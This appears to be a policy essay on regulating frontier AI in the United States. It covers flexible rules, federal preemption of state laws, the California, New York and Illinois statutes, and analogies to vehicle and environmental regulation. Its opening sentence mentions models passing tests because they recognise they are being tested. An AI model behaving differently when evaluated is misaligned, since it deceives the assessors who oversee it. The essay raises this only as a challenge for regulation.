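Advocates of flexible rules argue that so little is known about assessing frontier models that a legislature that sets fixed requirements is likely to get some of them wrong. Assessors cannot estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, and models may pass a test because they recognise that they are being tested.

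Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to limit digital copying at home by requiring digital recorders to restrict copies of copies. People soon started copying music on personal computers, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the law did not cover them. That mistake did little harm. Their other example, nuclear power, is much more serious if they are right. They suggest that excessive regulation kept out clean energy that would have prevented hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. High nuclear construction costs had other causes too, so not all of those deaths can be attributed to regulation.

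A poor test can also do harm by making people feel safe. Suppose 10 models are dangerous, and careful customers would prevent accidents with 6 of them, leaving 4 accidents. A new test keeps 4 of the dangerous models off the market and passes the other 6. If customers trust the certificate and become careless, so that they prevent only one accident in five, those 6 models will cause about 5 accidents, slightly more than there would have been without the test. With these numbers, the test would have to catch more than half of the dangerous models to reduce accidents.

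Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason in September 2024 for vetoing S.B. 1047, a California bill much stricter than the state's present law. He wrote that the bill, by covering only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public "a false sense of security". He also wanted rules informed by evidence of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he commissioned the California report on frontier AI published the following June.

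Winter and Bullock call their proposal "radical optionality". LawAI, where Winter is the director and Bullock is a senior research fellow, first published it on 20 April 2026 (LawAI, *Radical Optionality*, 2026). They assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form the change would take, and that AI's military uses will make some government oversight necessary. They also assume that a competent regulator takes years to build. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy rules for now but spend heavily on preparing to regulate.

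In practice, this means requiring developers to publish safety policies and report sensitive information to the government, protecting whistleblowers, paying for better tests and leaving definitions to an agency. The "radical" part is the budget, since Winter and Bullock want governments to spend an almost unlimited amount. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless would be worth paying for. That is too generous, because it would justify almost any project with some connection to AI, and skilled evaluators are scarcer than money. The basic plan does not depend on that argument, though.

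They accept that flexibility has a drawback. Early versions of S.B. 1047 left more of the definition of a covered model to regulators. Legislators later added a training-cost threshold of $100 million to the bill, probably to reassure start-ups that the law would never reach them.

Much of radical optionality requires durable law, although it is sometimes taken for an argument against such law. A regulator cannot spend years building expertise if its budget and its right to information end with each president. The abandoned reporting rule was almost exactly the kind of measure Winter and Bullock want, and it failed because it depended on an executive order.

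### Does waiting keep the options open?

Some people go further and think the government should set no requirements until the science is better. A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. In this example, there are two possible tests, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The better test would prevent 100 units of harm a year and the other would prevent 40. A year of research will show which is better. Switching from one test to the other would offset 30 units of prevented harm. The table shows the expected result over ten years.

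| Choice | Harm prevented in year 1 | Harm prevented in years 2 to 10 | Average switching cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one test permanently now | 70 | 630 | 0 | 700 |
| Wait a year, then adopt the better test | 0 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| Adopt one now and switch if necessary | 70 | 900 | 15 | 955 |

Starting with a test that officials can replace is better than waiting, unless switching costs more than 140. Waiting is still much better than making a permanent choice too early, so the case for it is strongest when people expect the first rule to be locked in.

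The calculation also assumes that the research will happen during the wait. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions this. Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and have little incentive to look for some kinds of harm. If nobody requires them to document or disclose anything, legislators may know little more after a year of waiting. The paper recommends starting with requirements that produce evidence.

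Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting before release, objects instead that the White House can already stop a release without a new statute and that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing whenever they like. He wants a framework that will outlast any one administration, but he would make each decision to block or release a model temporary and, as far as possible, reversible.

Waiting also gives voluntary practice time to become the standard. Developers began publishing safety frameworks of their own design in 2023, when they knew less about the risks than they do now. Twenty leading companies promised to do the same in Seoul in 2024, and California made publication a legal duty in 2025. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, says that parts of the Great American AI Act draft copied California's transparency rules almost word for word.

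Legislators may have been sensible to copy the practice of publishing frameworks, since they could see that companies were able to produce them. But nobody had to show that publishing a framework reduced risk more than, say, giving an inspector access to the laboratory. A government that waits for better science should expect companies, assessors and draft laws to be already arranged around whatever developers were doing in the meantime.

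### One national rule or many?

These arguments all arise in the dispute over *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. In November 2025, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). A month later, according to CSIS, he ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

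There are good reasons to want one national rule. If five states each required a different laboratory trial, a developer releasing four models a year would have to run twenty trials instead of four. Developers also can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rule for the whole country, even though people in other states can't vote in its elections.

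Congress has considered several ways to override state laws on AI.

| Proposal | State laws it would override | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models and systems | Ten years at first, then five in a failed compromise |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of any AI model | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | No end date |
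| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | More protective state laws would stand | Details depend on the full text |

The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The June draft of the Great American AI Act was much narrower, but its reach was uncertain because it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and the decision to release a model. Bullock expects courts to look more at what a state law does than at how it is labeled. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, and under federal law only the national government could give such orders. A state law on chatbots for children might fail in the same way if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the model.

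Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the draft in a letter, even though its restrictions on states would have lasted only three years. They warned that the industry would use the provision in court to attack state laws. Bullock worries more about laws that states have not yet passed. States would have been unable to regulate AI development in 2027, 2028 and most of 2029, when the risks might be greater and easier to see.

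The July FRONTIER Act largely dealt with the problem of scope. Rep. Trahan's office explains that the override would cover only the subjects the federal law regulates, and that states could still protect minors, apply their general laws and regulate companies that use AI. Bullock had written of the earlier draft that replacing state rules one for one with strong federal rules would be a very reasonable compromise. But the July bill also dropped the three-year limit. If its audits turned out weak, states could not require better ones, and the audit rules in the statute would stay until Congress amended them.

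Preemption could cause lock-in by blocking state laws, which offer a way around a federal veto because states have passed frontier AI laws far more easily than Congress has. Bullock supports a federal framework and thinks the draft contained the best one so far, but he judged the draft harmful on balance because it might have locked in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework indefinitely". He proposed narrowing the preemption and passing the rest, since he also thinks that doing nothing leaves the executive branch to improvise.

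Representative Trahan's November revision would set a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast. States could then still revise the rules, but only to make them stricter. A state that found a federal duty pointless could not try removing it. Someone would also have to decide which law is more protective. That is easy when comparing a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident with a 15-day one, but much harder when comparing a state's laboratory trial with a federal test that a developer's safeguards must pass.

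Congress compromised on car emissions. Since 1967, federal law has stopped states from setting their own standards for new cars, except that California can ask for permission to go further. Since 1977, other states have been able to copy California's standards but not write a third set, so carmakers face at most two. The compromise had let California try out stricter rules for more than half a century by June 2025, when Congress and President Trump cancelled three of its permissions, which shows that the arrangement is not secure. An AI law could give a similar role to one or two states willing to pay for a competent regulator.

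### Have the state laws served as experiments?

CSIS describes the states as laboratories that are trying out different approaches to AI. There are certainly differences among the three existing laws.

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
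| Outside assessment | Disclose whether used | Disclose whether used | Required |
| Power to write detailed rules | Little | Some, for the financial regulator | None stated |

So far, these laws have mostly given Congress useful evidence of what a legislature can pass, and little evidence of which rules make a release safer. S.B. 1047 would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers and required a way to shut models down completely. Newsom vetoed it, and none of the newer state laws has a shutdown requirement. California's legislators added third-party evaluation to S.B. 53 in July 2025 and later removed it.

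There is little evidence of that kind yet, because California's law took effect only in January 2026 and New York's will follow a year later. Even with all three in force, a comparison would be difficult because companies in one state would probably also be following the rules of another. A developer will probably write one safety framework for the whole country and report every incident by the shortest deadline, so California's 15-day deadline might never be properly tested.

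California's law has nevertheless exposed a weakness that would have been easy to miss in the text of a bill. Bullock points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with S.B. 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. The state has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. The draft Great American AI Act would have let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these documents. Whether or not its drafters had xAI in mind, they could see the weakness in practice.

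Illinois could provide something similar on audits. If developers there hire the cheapest assessors, as Bullock fears, legislators elsewhere will have a reason to license assessors or assign them. They will learn this only if Illinois publishes enough about the audits and no federal law ends them first.

A state experiment can also end without Congress passing a law to stop it. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that combined frontier safety plans with child protection plans for large chatbots, and it passed a House committee without opposition. Broadband Breakfast reports that in February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, so the federal pressure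 may only have delayed the experiment.

### Vehicle rules shared by many countries

Countries have long faced the same choice between one rule and many when regulating cars. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, a country that applies one of the agreement's vehicle regulations must accept approvals that other participating countries issue under it. If German officials approve a headlamp, its maker can sell it in Japan without a second approval. More than fifty countries have joined, including Australia, South Korea and most of Europe. The United States has not, because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

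These countries must also agree on revisions. An amendment used to need a two-thirds majority of those voting. Since 2017 it has needed four-fifths, which gives countries outside the EU more influence, because the EU votes on behalf of all its members. After the vote, an amendment can still fail if more than a fifth of the countries applying the regulation object within six months.

The regulation on steering shows the drawback of rules that are hard to change. Until a 2017 amendment, it allowed a car to steer itself continuously only at parking speeds, although the car could nudge a driver back into the lane. American carmakers did not need permission to offer automated steering on motorways. Caution may have been wise, but regulators had set the limit long before anyone could test such systems on ordinary roads.

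But shared rules are not always slower to change. In June 2020 the participating countries adopted a regulation that let a car drive itself in a motorway lane at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and two years later they agreed to raise the limit to 130. Adaptive headlights, which dim only the part of the beam that would dazzle other drivers, were on sale in Europe for years before the United States allowed them. Toyota asked the American regulator to change its rule in 2013. The regulator needed no other country's agreement, but it did not change the rule until 2022.

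How easily an agreement can be changed probably depends less on the number of parties than on whether they want the same thing and have someone working steadily on the text. Specialists on the UN vehicle rules meet several times a year, whether or not there has been an accident. AI has the beginnings of such a group, since the American and British testing institutes have examined some models together before release.

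If those institutes accepted each other's results, a developer could avoid repeating the same biology test in two countries. The institutes would then have to agree before replacing the test. The UN system partly solves this by letting a country keep accepting approvals under an older version of a regulation while others move to the new one. A similar rule for AI would let Britain adopt a better test without waiting for everyone. But a developer might then look for the country with the oldest test. The institutes could prevent that by requiring each country to accept results from the latest version and letting it refuse results from earlier ones.

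### Firm duties and open tests

A statute might set a regime's duties and powers while leaving its tests open to change. It would require developers to undergo assessment, give a regulator access to their records, and let the regulator stop a dangerous release. Companies would know that lobbying at the next election could not remove the duty to undergo assessment. Officials would choose the tests and could adopt a better one without an act of Congress.

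The US Clean Air Act has included a duty to protect public health with an adequate margin of safety since 1970, while the EPA has repeatedly changed the limits for particles. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this pattern. It puts duties and emergency powers in the statute and leaves the minimum requirements for safety frameworks to regulations.

The division can fail if legislators put too demanding a condition on a power. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict chemicals that posed an unreasonable risk, but only through the least burdensome requirement that would give adequate protection. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not properly compared it with milder measures. The EPA then rarely used the power until Congress removed the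 condition in 2016.

The FRONTIER Act's requirement that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk could have a similar weakness. Since nobody can estimate that risk reliably, a developer could contest almost any finding that its mitigation was inadequate. Better tests would help only a little, because the difficulty lies in the legal requirement itself, which is hard to change.

Legislators may also lock in the wrong target for regulation. The EU AI Act lets officials adjust its compute threshold, but its duties apply to individual models. Winter and Bullock note that this has already caused confusion over when a modified model counts as a new one. If the main danger came from many models working together inside a company, officials might be free to improve their tests of each model but have no clear authority to examine the combination. A duty to control serious risks from a company's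 AI systems would give officials more flexibility, although companies would find it less predictable.

The opposite failure occurs when the statute makes assessment mandatory but officials use their discretion to make it meaningless. A commerce secretary who thinks AI safety is a distraction could approve a test that every model passes. Developers would still submit to assessment, and the statute would be unchanged. Bullock has a milder version of this worry about the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, who has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. Bullock would still want a good framework enacted, because a later official could use the powers properly.

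Congress could make that kind of weakening harder while still letting officials change the tests. It could require them, before dropping a test, to run it alongside its replacement on the same models and publish which dangerous behaviours each one found. Classified details could go instead to a congressional committee and an outside panel with security clearance. In an emergency, officials could add a new test at once and do the comparison before removing the old one. An administration determined to weaken the regime could still do so, but it would first have to produce evidence that its critics could use in court or at the next election.
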